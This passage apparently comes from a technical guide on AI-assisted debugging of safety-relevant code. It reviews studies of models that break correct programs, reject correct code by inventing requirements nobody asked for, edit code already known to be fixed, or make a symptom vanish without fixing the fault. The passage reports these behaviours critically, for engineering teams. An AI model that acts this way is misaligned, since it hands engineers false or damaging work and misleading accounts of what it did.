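The last column is the share of programs that would be correct in the long run if the two rates stayed constant. Let *p* be the share of correct programs before a pass. Afterwards the correct ones are those that the model left correct plus those that it repaired:

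p′ = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

The share stops changing at p = α/(α + β), where p′ = p. For the first row this is 0.062/0.355, or about 17%. If every program were correct at the start, 71% would be correct after one pass, 52% after two and 27% after five.

A team can use the same formula to decide when a single pass is worth running. The pass repairs a share α(1 − *p*) of the collection and breaks a share β*p*, so it helps only when *p* is below the long-run value. For mature software, *p* is usually far above 17%. If 95% of the programs were correct, a pass with the first row's rates would repair about 0.3% of the collection and break about 28%.

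The actual rates were not constant. With single-pass edits, Gemini's repair rate was 0.062 in runs that began with a correct program and 0.023 in runs that began with a wrong one. The model may have found it easier to restore programs it had broken itself. The runs also tended to get stuck. In one, the model changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k` and changed it back on the next pass, with a fluent explanation each time. The 17% therefore illustrates how the two rates trade off, but it is a poor forecast for any particular program.

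The conditions were also very unfavourable. Both models were small and already old. In FixedBench terms, they were free to report bugs but had nothing to check them against, because they could not run tests or see earlier versions, and the prompt did not tell them what the program was supposed to do.

Newer agents with tools do much less damage. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved each agent's patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on all of them. For GPT-6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, 88% of the runs that reached a passing patch kept it passing to the end. In 8% the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, and in 4% it broke the patch and finished with a failing one. Across all the models and benchmarks, the share of these runs that ended with a failing patch was between 1% and 8%. This share differs from β because it covers everything an agent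 does after its first passing patch, and because these agents had a real bug report and could run the program. But it is the closest recent measurement to β, and it is several times lower than 0.293.

### Counting false alarms

A model that edits correct code is in effect acting on a false alarm. Models also raise false alarms when they are only asked to judge code, even if they are told what it should do. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five older models short programs, each with a description of what it should do, and asked whether the code met the description. On one benchmark of Python functions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct programs. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 36% of them, while the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. With the same change, the share of correct programs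 that GPT-4o rejected rose from 26% to 73%. Most of the models shifted in this direction, though not in every setting.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons behind 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, the model relied on a requirement it had added itself. For the motor controller, it might complain that the repaired code does not filter out noise, even though nobody asked for that. Requiring a failing input for each claim would expose many of these wrong rejections with little effort.

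For larger programs, even deciding what counts as a false alarm is hard. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs present then that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents built on ten models then searched the old versions for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of these bugs. In every run, at most 8.1% of the agent's findings matched one of them.

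Paina and colleagues had a panel of models check samples of the findings, with instructions to demonstrate each bug on real input. The panel confirmed about 85%, whereas a naive count would class over 90% of the findings as false alarms. The panel confirmed only 64% to 73% of the sampled findings from three of the tested models. A person who graded 180 of the sampled findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of the clear cases.

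Most of the findings were therefore real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect search, reporting exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would match the 18-month list only 26% to 47% of the time. They also found that agents and maintainers attend to different kinds of bug:

| | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
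|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Missing reset of stored state | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Bug that appears only in a specific environment | 4.7% | 10.8% |

The motor controller's missing reset is a type of fault that agents report about twice as often as maintainers fix it. An agent would find it harder to notice that the controller misreads one supported model of current sensor, or that it fails only on a particular circuit board.

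A team that wants to count false alarms has to define the term. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, report how they sorted 45 findings from an AI scanner. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong: the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner therefore raised 40 false alarms if only vulnerabilities count, but four if any real bug counts.

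Neither count is quite enough for safety-relevant software. The team needs to know whether the behaviour is real, whether it violates a requirement, and whether it could contribute to an injury or a breach. A demonstration on real input can establish the first, but the other two require someone who knows the product. A finding shouldn't be dismissed because the bug was left unfixed, since Paina and colleagues note that maintainers may not have known about it or had time for it. Sorting findings also takes work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

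If an agent searches the motor controller's code and reports no faults, the team has no basis for treating the code as fault-free, because the best run in PROBE missed almost four fifths of the bugs that maintainers later fixed.

### A procedure for confirming the fault

The agent or an engineer should first reproduce the failure on the exact version the team intends to change, and save the failing test. Agents sometimes edit code even after recognising that it is already fixed, so withholding permission to change the program at this stage is safer than relying on instructions alone. The agent can still write and run tests. An engineer then compares the failure with the bug report and the requirement, because a test can fail for an unrelated reason.

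The model's instructions should list "no change needed" as an acceptable result and specify the evidence required for it. If the reported fault has already been fixed, good evidence is a test that fails on the old version and passes on the current one. A test that passes on both may not create the condition that activates the fault.

"Could not reproduce" should be a separate result. A fault that depends on timing, temperature or a worn connector may not appear when an engineer tests the device at a desk, and the report should then stay open. An agent that can only fix the code or declare it sound will do one or the other in these cases.

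Some teams filter bug reports before passing them to a repair agent. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2026) describes a filter at Google that uses a model's confidence to predict from the report whether the agent is likely to succeed. Dropping the unpromising reports raised the success rate of single attempts from 11% to 21%. The filter does not confirm that there is a fault, because it does not examine the code and relies on somebody having already established that a code change is needed.

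When the result is "no change needed", the team should also check for a partial fix. Repeating the original test isn't enough, because an incomplete fix often handles the exact case that was reported. The team should start from the requirement and vary the conditions around the reported failure. For the motor controller, this means testing low samples just under 40 A as well as at 39 A, one low sample between two high ones, and several low samples in a row. A low sample of 39.8 A would expose the colleague's incomplete reset. An agent can propose and run these tests, but an engineer should confirm the expected results, because an agent that has misread the requirement would repeat the mistake in every test.

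Nobody has measured how well this second check works. Gloaguen and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from editing correct code without making them too passive about code that is still broken. For now, a team that closes a safety-relevant report without a change should hold the conclusion that none was needed to the same standard of evidence as a repair.

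## Locating the fault

Once the team has confirmed that the motor controller trips too early, it needs to know which part of the program to change. There is little to search in four lines of code, but in a real product the early shut-off could come from the sensor driver, the scheduler that decides how often the code runs, or a configuration file with the wrong limit. An engineer may patch the wrong one and still make the symptom disappear.

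Models' measured accuracy at locating faults ranges from below 5% to 99.9%. Some of that spread reflects the age of the models, but one model's accuracy fell from 53% to 5% when only the test programs changed.

### Source code, a failing test, or a run

A model can look for a fault using only the source code and a description of what the program should do. It works out what each line would do and looks for a mismatch with the description. For the motor controller, it would have to notice that "consecutive" implies a reset and that no line performs one. Older models were poor at following a program this way. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that they correctly predicted the output of short Python functions only 46% to 81% of the time, whereas recent reasoning models manage 93% to 98%.

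A failing test adds evidence about where to look, because the fault must affect something that the test executes. Spectrum-based localisation, which predates language models, turns this into a score for each line. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, uses a common version called Ochiai:

s(ℓ) = n_f(ℓ) / √(N_f · (n_f(ℓ) + n_p(ℓ)))

Here N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f(ℓ) and n_p(ℓ) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute line ℓ. A line scores 1 if every failing test executes it and no passing test does. The third column below shows the scores from the motor controller's two tests. The last column shows the scores after adding a third test, a steady 30 A, which passes.

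| Line | Tests that execute it | Score | Score with the 30 A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (current > 40.0)` | both | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| `over_count = over_count + 1;` | both | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| `if (over_count >= 3)` | both | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| `shut_off();` | both | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With two tests, the method can't distinguish the lines at all. Adding the third test ranks the increment and the shut-off first. These are reasonably close to the fault, but the method can't score the fault itself because it is a missing line.

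A language model can use the same evidence more flexibly. In AutoFL, a localisation tool from 2024, the model starts from a failing test, its error message and the call stack (the chain of functions active when the test failed). It can then list the files and functions the test executed, read any of them, explain the bug and name a function as the likely location of the fault.

The third approach is to run the program and watch its state. An agent could replay the field log and print `over_count` after each sample to find the first wrong value. The agent can do this with a short script or an interactive debugger, which pauses the program at a chosen line and then runs it step by step.

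### Near-perfect accuracy on short programs

Daxerer and colleagues compared these approaches on current models. They took 150 solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles and planted five types of fault: a number off by one, a wrong arithmetic operator, wrong logic, a wrong variable, and a returned value replaced by a constant. Each fault changed one expression on one line and made at least one test fail. This produced 610 faulty programs from 144 of the solutions.

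To check whether the models were merely recognising familiar code, the researchers rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that left its behaviour unchanged. The first renamed the variables to single letters. The second disguised values, for example by writing `7 - 7` for zero. The third restructured loops and conditions, and the fourth added generic comments and code that has no effect. The fifth mixed the other four. The researchers kept a rewritten program only if it failed the same test in the same way and if restoring the original expression made it pass, which left 3,022 programs.

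Three agents then searched for the faults. One ran on OpenAI's Sol 6.1, one on OpenAI's Luna 6, and one on Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Each agent received the puzzle's description and the faulty program, but not the tests, and had to name one line as the fault. The agents each tried every program twice without tools, twice with optional tools for running and debugging it, and twice with an instruction to use those tools, for a total of 65,376 runs. The table gives Top-1 accuracy in percent.

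| Model | Programs | No tools | Optional tools | Instructed to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | original | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| Luna 6 | rewritten | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 | original | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | rewritten | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Sol 6.1 | original | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Sol 6.1 | rewritten | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Sol 6.1 scored 99.9% on the rewritten programs, with only a handful of wrong answers in 6,044 runs. Renaming and padding made almost no difference to any model's accuracy, even though padding made the typical program five times as long. Restructuring loops and conditions lowered the accuracy of Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

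In most of the resulting errors, the agent blamed a double negation. The restructuring had wrapped some conditions in one, as in `not (not (current > 40.0))`, and running the program shows that these conditions still work as intended. They made up less than 8% of the lines, but in about 70% of the new wrong answers, the agent chose one of them as the fault. (A new wrong answer is one on a fault that the same agent had found both times in the original program.) Daxerer and colleagues suggest that the prompt contributed, because it told the agents that the program contained one injected bug. Some of the real faults were added or removed negations, so a double negation could look like a planted fault.

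This would explain why tools helped most on these programs. Instructing the agents to use tools removed 63% of Luna 6's errors on the rewritten programs and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. It also made the three models use 15 to 27 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) and take 5 to 8 times as long. Sol 6.1 did not improve, because it had almost no errors to remove.

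When tools were optional, Qwen 3.8 kept the whole gain and Luna 6 kept most of it, at a much lower cost. Given the choice, the agents opened the interactive debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran short scripts instead, while Luna 6 usually answered from the source code alone.

Using tools multiplies the cost, but the added amount is small. Luna 6 cost $0.32 per thousand faults without tools and $1.60 when instructed to use them. The difference is about a tenth of a cent per fault, which is too little to justify skipping a safety check. Using a stronger model helped more than adding a debugger. Sol 6.1 without tools was more accurate than either of the other two models with tools, and took about five seconds per fault.

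These figures also depend on what counts as a correct answer. The rewriting often split one statement over several lines, and Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of those lines. If they had accepted only the line with the changed expression, Luna 6's accuracy on rewritten programs without tools would have been 89.4% instead of 96.7%. Accepting any line of the statement looks fair, because in an audit of 135 answers that named a different line of the right statement, the agent's explanation identified the real fault in 133.

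Daxerer and colleagues state that their results do not carry over directly to programs with many files, incomplete specifications, or faults that span several statements. The median faulty program had 12 to 14 lines. The puzzles had been public since before July 2024, so the models could have recognised them even after rewriting. Each program came with a precise description and contained exactly one fault, and the models were told in the prompt that a fault was present. Every planted fault altered an existing expression, so the set could not have included the motor controller's fault, which was a missing line.

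### Why earlier models failed after harmless rewrites

A similar experiment on older models had a very different result. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted one-line faults in 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models to locate them. Whenever a model succeeded, the researchers rewrote the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again. In 78% of cases, the model missed the fault it had already found. The experiment consisted of 750,013 localisation tasks.

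The rewrites were simple. After the researchers inserted dead code, which never affects the result, the models found only 20% of the faults they had found before. The figure was 26% with misleading comments and 29% with misleading variable names. In one program, a simulated car moved by the wrong amount because of a planted error in its position calculation. With dead code present, the model identified a logging call inside a block that could never run as the fault.

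The order of the code also affected how well models located faults. Shuffling the functions in Java programs cut accuracy by 83%. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last.

Daxerer and colleagues offer three possible reasons why their own results differ: Haroon and colleagues counted only faults that a model had already located once, used programs that averaged 250 lines, and tested mostly models that dated from March 2025.

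The counting rule can inflate the loss. A model that finds a fault in half of its attempts will miss it half of the time when rerun on the unchanged program. Many of these models were probably that inconsistent, since they started from low accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the strongest, located between 32% and 83% of the faults in the original programs, depending on the language and the type of fault. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because adding dead code caused more misses than renaming variables, and random variation would affect both equally.

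The effect of program length is harder to judge. Daxerer and colleagues' padding had no clear effect on accuracy, but it only lengthened programs from about 13 lines to about 65, still far short of 250 lines. The age of the models probably matters a lot. Haroon and colleagues saw gains of only 1% to 2% between successive versions of Claude and Gemini, and concluded that newer models had barely improved at this kind of reasoning. The results from October 2026 suggest that this conclusion is out of date, at least for short programs. Running the newer models on the older study's programs would separate the effects of age and length, but neither group did this.

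### Comments that describe the wrong behaviour

The comments in Daxerer and colleagues' padding were generic, such as a warning not to modify the code, and none described the code falsely. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested false descriptions on 17 models, but in a different task, predicting the output of Python programs. A model needs this skill to locate a fault from source alone.

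When the models answered directly, misleading comments lowered their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Misleading messages in print statements did the same, although they don't affect the value the program returns. A plausible but wrong hint about the result lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, and by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on programs that people had written for LeetCode. *CodeCrash* reports in its final abstract an average loss of 23.2%, or 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step first.

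Models trained to reason at length were less affected by most of these distractions, but they used two to three times as many tokens. One of them, QwQ-32B, generated over 12,000 unnecessary tokens in response to a contradictory hint. All of the models are now old, and the size of the effect on current ones is uncertain.

This problem is likely in safety-relevant code because its comments often restate the requirement. Suppose the line that increments `over_count` carries the comment "count consecutive samples above the limit". A model that reads the comment as a requirement will find the fault at once, but one that reads it as a description of the code may conclude that the counting is correct and look elsewhere. A team can ask the model to locate the fault twice, once with the comments and once without, and have an engineer read the comments if the location changes. Deleting all comments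 would be a mistake because a comment may be the only written record of the requirement.

### From small programs to real projects

Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, tested the same four models on faults from small programs and from real projects. The small programs came from HumanEval-Java, a set of 163 faults inserted by hand. The real faults came from Defects4J, which holds 395 past faults from six open-source Java projects. Each model received a Java source file and had to list the faulty lines. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly those lines.

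Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. On a single attempt, it was right for 53% of the small programs and 5% of the real faults. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one right answer rose to 68.7% for the small programs but only 5.8% for the real faults. Adding the bug report raised the ten-attempt result for real faults to 23.9%. The table shows how the results for ten attempts vary with the number of faulty lines in the file.

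| Faulty lines in the file | Small programs | Real projects, source only | Real projects, with bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 10.1% | 46.1% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 or more | 47.1% (8 files) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even when only one line is faulty, models locate it much less often in real projects than in small programs, and giving them the bug report closes about half of that gap. The report describes which of the program's many behaviours someone has complained about, which a model can't determine from a source file alone. About a quarter of the defective files in Defects4J had four or more faulty lines, and the bug report did not help with those.

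The scoring is strict, since an answer that names three of four faulty lines counts as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better by a more lenient measure. When it had the bug report, about 41% of the lines it named were faulty, and it named about a third of the faulty lines. An engineer could use such an answer as a starting point. The models also worked without tools, so they could not run a test or open a second file. But they may have had an unfair advantage from seeing the bugs in training. Haroon and colleagues avoided Defects4J because it has become part of models' training data.

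Bug reports can also be misleading. *ConFL* (2026) studies concurrent programs, which run several activities at once, and gives examples from the database Apache Druid. One report mentions the class `WorkerTaskMonitor`, but the fault is several layers away in `RemoteTaskRunner`. It is a race, meaning that the result depends on the timing of the activities. Another report names no class or method at all. An existing localisation tool that relied only on reports did much worse when they were incomplete or misleading. Similarly, if the motor controller's bug report wrongly attributed the problem to a noisy sensor, a model could look for the fault in the sensor driver.

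### Crashes in a database of 35 million lines

SAP HANA, a commercial database, has more than 35 million lines of code in about 110,000 files. When it crashes at a customer's site, the developers often can't reproduce the crash because the data that caused it is private. They have only a crash dump, a record of the program's state at that moment. *Finding the Needle in the Crash Stack* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) adapts AutoFL to this situation as AutoCrashFL.

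The median crash dump had about 3.1 million tokens, 24 times what the model, GPT-4o, could take in at once. AutoCrashFL therefore gave the model tools that fetched only two sections of the dump, the crash signal and the call stack. Two further tools showed the code around a given line and found where the program defined a name. AutoCrashFL ran the model ten times per crash. In each run, the model chose which tools to use, wrote an explanation and named one or more suspicious files. A run that named *k* files gave each of them 1/*k* points, and AutoCrashFL ranked the files by their total points.

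Kang and colleagues tried this on 454 crashes that developers had already fixed. They counted a ranking as correct if the fix had changed the top-ranked file. Fixes changed more than four files on average. The better of two baselines listed the files from the crash record, starting with those linked to unhandled exceptions.

| | Faulty file ranked first | Within the first three | Within the first ten |
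|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCrashFL | 30% | 50% | 56% |
| Better baseline | 17% | 43% | 65% |

The model was clearly better at choosing the first file to open. The baseline did better over the first ten files, mainly because its lists were four times as long. When the researchers appended the baseline's files to the model's list, the combined list reached 68%.

The model's advantage over a baseline depended on the type of crash. In null-pointer crashes, the program tries to use an address that was never set, and the call stack usually shows exactly where it failed. AutoCrashFL ranked a faulty file first in 32% of these cases, against 28% for the baseline. When the program had stopped itself after a failed internal check, the end of the call stack shows only the check. AutoCrashFL ranked a faulty file first in 28% of those cases, against 11% for the baseline.

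AutoCrashFL also produces a confidence score, calculated as the top file's points divided by the number of runs. The top file was right in 38.3% of cases when the score was above 0.66, in 21.1% when it was between 0.33 and 0.66, and in 18.2% when it was below 0.33. The score can help a team decide which crashes to look at first, but it is badly calibrated because the top file was usually wrong even when agreement between runs was high.

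A model can also name the right file without understanding the crash. Kang and colleagues had a model compare AutoCrashFL's explanations with summaries written after the fix. The explanation for the top-ranked file matched the summary in 25% of crashes. One explanation counted as a match although it fell well short of a diagnosis, saying only that a file "could exhibit problematic behavior" if it did not synchronise access to its job queues properly.

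GPT-4o was already an old model when these results appeared, and a current one would very likely do better. The task would still be hard, though, because a crash dump provides no requirement, no failing test and no way to rerun the program. On average, only 37% of the faulty files appeared in the call stack, so the model often had to find a file that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

Newer models also struggle with large programs when they have no failure to start from. Paina and colleagues found that agents asked to audit a whole project for bugs reported only a handful and found under 1% of those that maintainers later fixed. Running a separate session on each small group of files raised that share roughly tenfold. More reasoning also helped. GPT-5.6 Luna found 5.3% of the bugs at its lowest effort, for a total cost of $8, and 17.3% at its highest, for $131. A team that suspects a fault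 somewhere in a large program should therefore give the agent one part at a time.

### Does knowing the location help the repair?

Many repair tools first locate the fault and then let the model change only the code there. When the edit succeeds, the location may have helped, but the edit may also have succeeded because it was small, or because any second attempt might have worked. Jha set up an experiment with a placebo to separate these explanations.

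Jha started with 488 Python programs that three models had written and that failed their tests. Jha used the Ochiai score to identify the most suspicious lines, then gave the models 16 attempts of each of three kinds. In the first, the model wrote a new solution without seeing the failed one. In the second, it replaced only the suspicious lines. In the third, the placebo, it replaced an equally long passage chosen at random.

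Most of the programs had no location to test, because only 44 of the 488 (9.0%) both failed a test that a user could see and had usable scores. Another 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. Jha therefore used a stronger set of tests, which real users would not have, and got a location for 177 programs.

| Kind of attempt | Successful attempts | Attempts that left the program unchanged |
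|---|---|---|
| New solution | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Edit at the suspicious lines | 4.3% | 48.9% |
| Edit at random lines | 1.1% | 41.4% |

Starting again clearly worked for more programs than editing the suspicious lines. For 40 programs, only the new solutions ever succeeded, while for 3, only the edits did. For a fourth model, tested separately on 62 programs, these counts were 25 and 0. One of the original three models, Gemma 4, showed no clear difference between the two methods.

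The suspicious lines did better than the placebo on 11 programs and worse on 1. The difference was statistically significant with the models pooled but not for any single model, so Jha describes the benefit of the location as suggestive.

The edits did badly partly because the model so often restored the exact lines that had been removed. It had written those lines originally, and the surrounding code still implied them. But new solutions also did better than edits when Jha counted only attempts that changed something, and letting the model replace five lines instead of one did not reverse the result.

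The experiment is weaker evidence about safety-relevant software than the margin suggests, because the locations came from test coverage rather than a model's diagnosis, the models had 24 to 32 billion parameters, and the programs were single functions or classes. A new solution took 371 tokens on average. In a certified product, rewriting a working module from scratch would discard all the evidence the team has gathered for it. Jha also cites a study of whole projects in which naming the file to edit did help. Repairs rose from 44.7% to about 49% with a predicted file and to 52.4% with the right one. That study had no placebo and no comparison with fresh attempts, so some of the gain may have another cause.

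The warning against restricting the model too tightly does seem to transfer. If a tool permits changes only to the line that increments `over_count`, the model can't easily add a reset in an `else` branch below it. The location is more useful as a place for the model and the engineer to start reading.

### When to trust a named location

The near-perfect results came from programs short enough to read in full, with a precise description and a single fault. A team can sometimes create similar conditions. If it has already traced the early shut-off to one module, it can give a current model that module, the written requirement and the failing log, and the first answer will probably be right. Here too, the prompt should allow for no fault or more than one. Judging by the double negations, an agent that expects exactly one planted bug may well name the oddest-looking line.

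Trust should fall as these conditions disappear. Without a written requirement, the model has to guess what counts as wrong. If the program is too large for the model to read, the answer depends on which files it happened to open. If the fault spans several places, the model may find one and overlook the others. The team can quickly test whether an answer rests on the code's behaviour or its appearance by making harmless changes, such as renaming the variables and reordering the functions, and asking again. If the answer changes, it deserves little trust, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

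Running the program gives better evidence than any of this. A good diagnosis predicts the program's state at a point before the failure becomes visible, such as the value of `over_count` after the first 39 A sample, and an engineer can check that prediction.

Making the symptom disappear is much weaker confirmation of the fault's location. Changing the limit in `if (over_count >= 3)` from 3 to 4 would also stop the early shut-off in the field log, and an agent could present that line as the fault. The 60 A test would expose the mistake because the motor would stop one sample late, but many real test suites have no such test. The engineer should therefore look for the first moment when the program's state departs from the requirement, and ask which line caused the departure or should have prevented it.

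When a team can't run the program, as with the SAP HANA crashes, it can use the location a model names only to decide which code to read first. An engineer who opened the first three files on AutoCrashFL's list would have found a faulty one for half of those crashes.

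## Asking the same question more than once

An engineer who gives a model the same files and asks twice why a motor controller trips early may get two different answers, such as a missing reset and then a noisy current sensor. Asking again takes little effort, so it is natural to ask several times and trust the most common answer. How much this helps depends on why the answers differ and whether all the runs can be wrong in the same way.

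### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose that at some point in the diagnosis, at a temperature of 1, "counter" has a 70% chance of coming next and "sensor" has 30%. At 0.5 the chances become 84% and 16%, and at zero the server always picks "counter". *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls a temperature of zero deterministic in its background section. This is true of the formula but not of real servers, because a temperature of zero removes only random sampling and leaves several other causes of variation.

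| Cause | What changes between runs | Does temperature zero remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The token that the server draws | Yes |
| Numerical differences | Rounding, which depends on server load and hardware | No |
| Provider updates | The model or its default settings | No |
| Wording | The question itself | No |
| The agent's path | The files it opens and the commands it runs | No, though runs tend to split later |

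The numerical differences arise because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). The diagnosis of the motor controller can therefore depend on how busy the service is. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers this varying load the main reason that hosted models are not deterministic. In the company's test, summarised in the forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism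 in LLM Inference*, 1,000 repeats of one prompt produced 80 different answers. After engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, every repeat produced the same answer.

Such small errors can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 50% and "have" 44% in one run, but in another run "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points on easy coding problems, and 9 points for one model on competition mathematics. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

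A team that runs its own model can largely remove this cause. vLLM, a widely used serving program, has a setting that makes the output independent of batch size and request order. *Vosti* (2026) lists caching and the splitting of long prompts as further sources of variation. Determinism slows the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required deterministic output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

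Users may not be able to adjust the temperature of a hosted model. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library for calling different providers' models. An error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows the same restriction for one of OpenAI's models. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because outputs can differ even with the same seed and sampling settings (*CoRun*, 2026).

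Provider updates can change a model's answers even when the team's own code stays the same. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists several such changes. For example, a request that doesn't specify a reasoning effort now runs at medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. Specifying the model by name helps, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that a hosted model's build, load and routing can still change at any time.

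Teams have more control over wording. In FixedBench, adding little more than one sentence to the prompt made unneeded edits much rarer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites studies in which much smaller changes, to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples, shifted performance substantially.

Agents magnify these differences, because each step depends on the ones before it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

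### How much the answers vary

Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025), in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, measured this variation for GPT-4, which was already an old model. They gave it 20 faulty Python programs from QuixBugs, a collection of small algorithms with known faults, and asked it to correct each one several times at each of three temperatures. The paper's conclusion gives a total of 540 outputs, or nine runs per program at each temperature, but its abstract and result tables give three runs, or 180 outputs. The counts below come from the result tables.

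| Temperature | Repairs that passed the tests | Programs repaired every time | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 37 of 60 (62%) | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Er and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures make repairs less reliable, but the difference between 70% and 62% is only five answers. The "sometimes" column is more informative. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4 repaired seven of the 20 programs in some runs but not in others.

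They measured textual agreement separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical text. It was a poor guide to behaviour. At temperature zero, the repairs of a breadth-first search program scored only 0.40, yet all three passed the tests. The repairs of a linked-list program scored 0.91, and only one of the three passed. (The paper is ambiguous about whether it compared the outputs with one another or with the correct program, but text and behaviour disagree on either reading.)

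Newer models can vary their code between runs without affecting whether it is correct. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. On harder tasks, correctness can vary too. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs on web development tasks, also at temperature zero. For the model M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between passing and failing, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) for GLM-5.

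Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, with 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and took each combination through all 500 tasks ten times. The success rate of a combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst pass through the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, and with one model, DeepSWE-preview, and one of the agent programs, it lowered the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

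Some current models have steadier scores. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications whose requirements keep changing, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate. The average can also stay steady while results on individual tasks change, because tasks that switch from fail to pass offset those that switch from pass to fail.

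This variation also affects a team's choice of model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Runs of the same combination differed more than the combinations' averages did, so a comparison based on three runs each favoured the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two agents' benchmark scores at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 16(σ/δ)² runs of the whole benchmark per agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs in points. At σ = 1.5, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, that means 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises repeated independent runs before declaring one agent better than another.

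### Whether others can repeat the measurements

Published results on models in software engineering are often hard to reproduce. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and their accompanying materials for seven kinds of problem: code and its execution, data, documentation, software environment, versioning, the model, and legal or practical access. The model category covers problems that older software research didn't have, such as unpublished prompts, missing temperature settings and closed models that change after publication.

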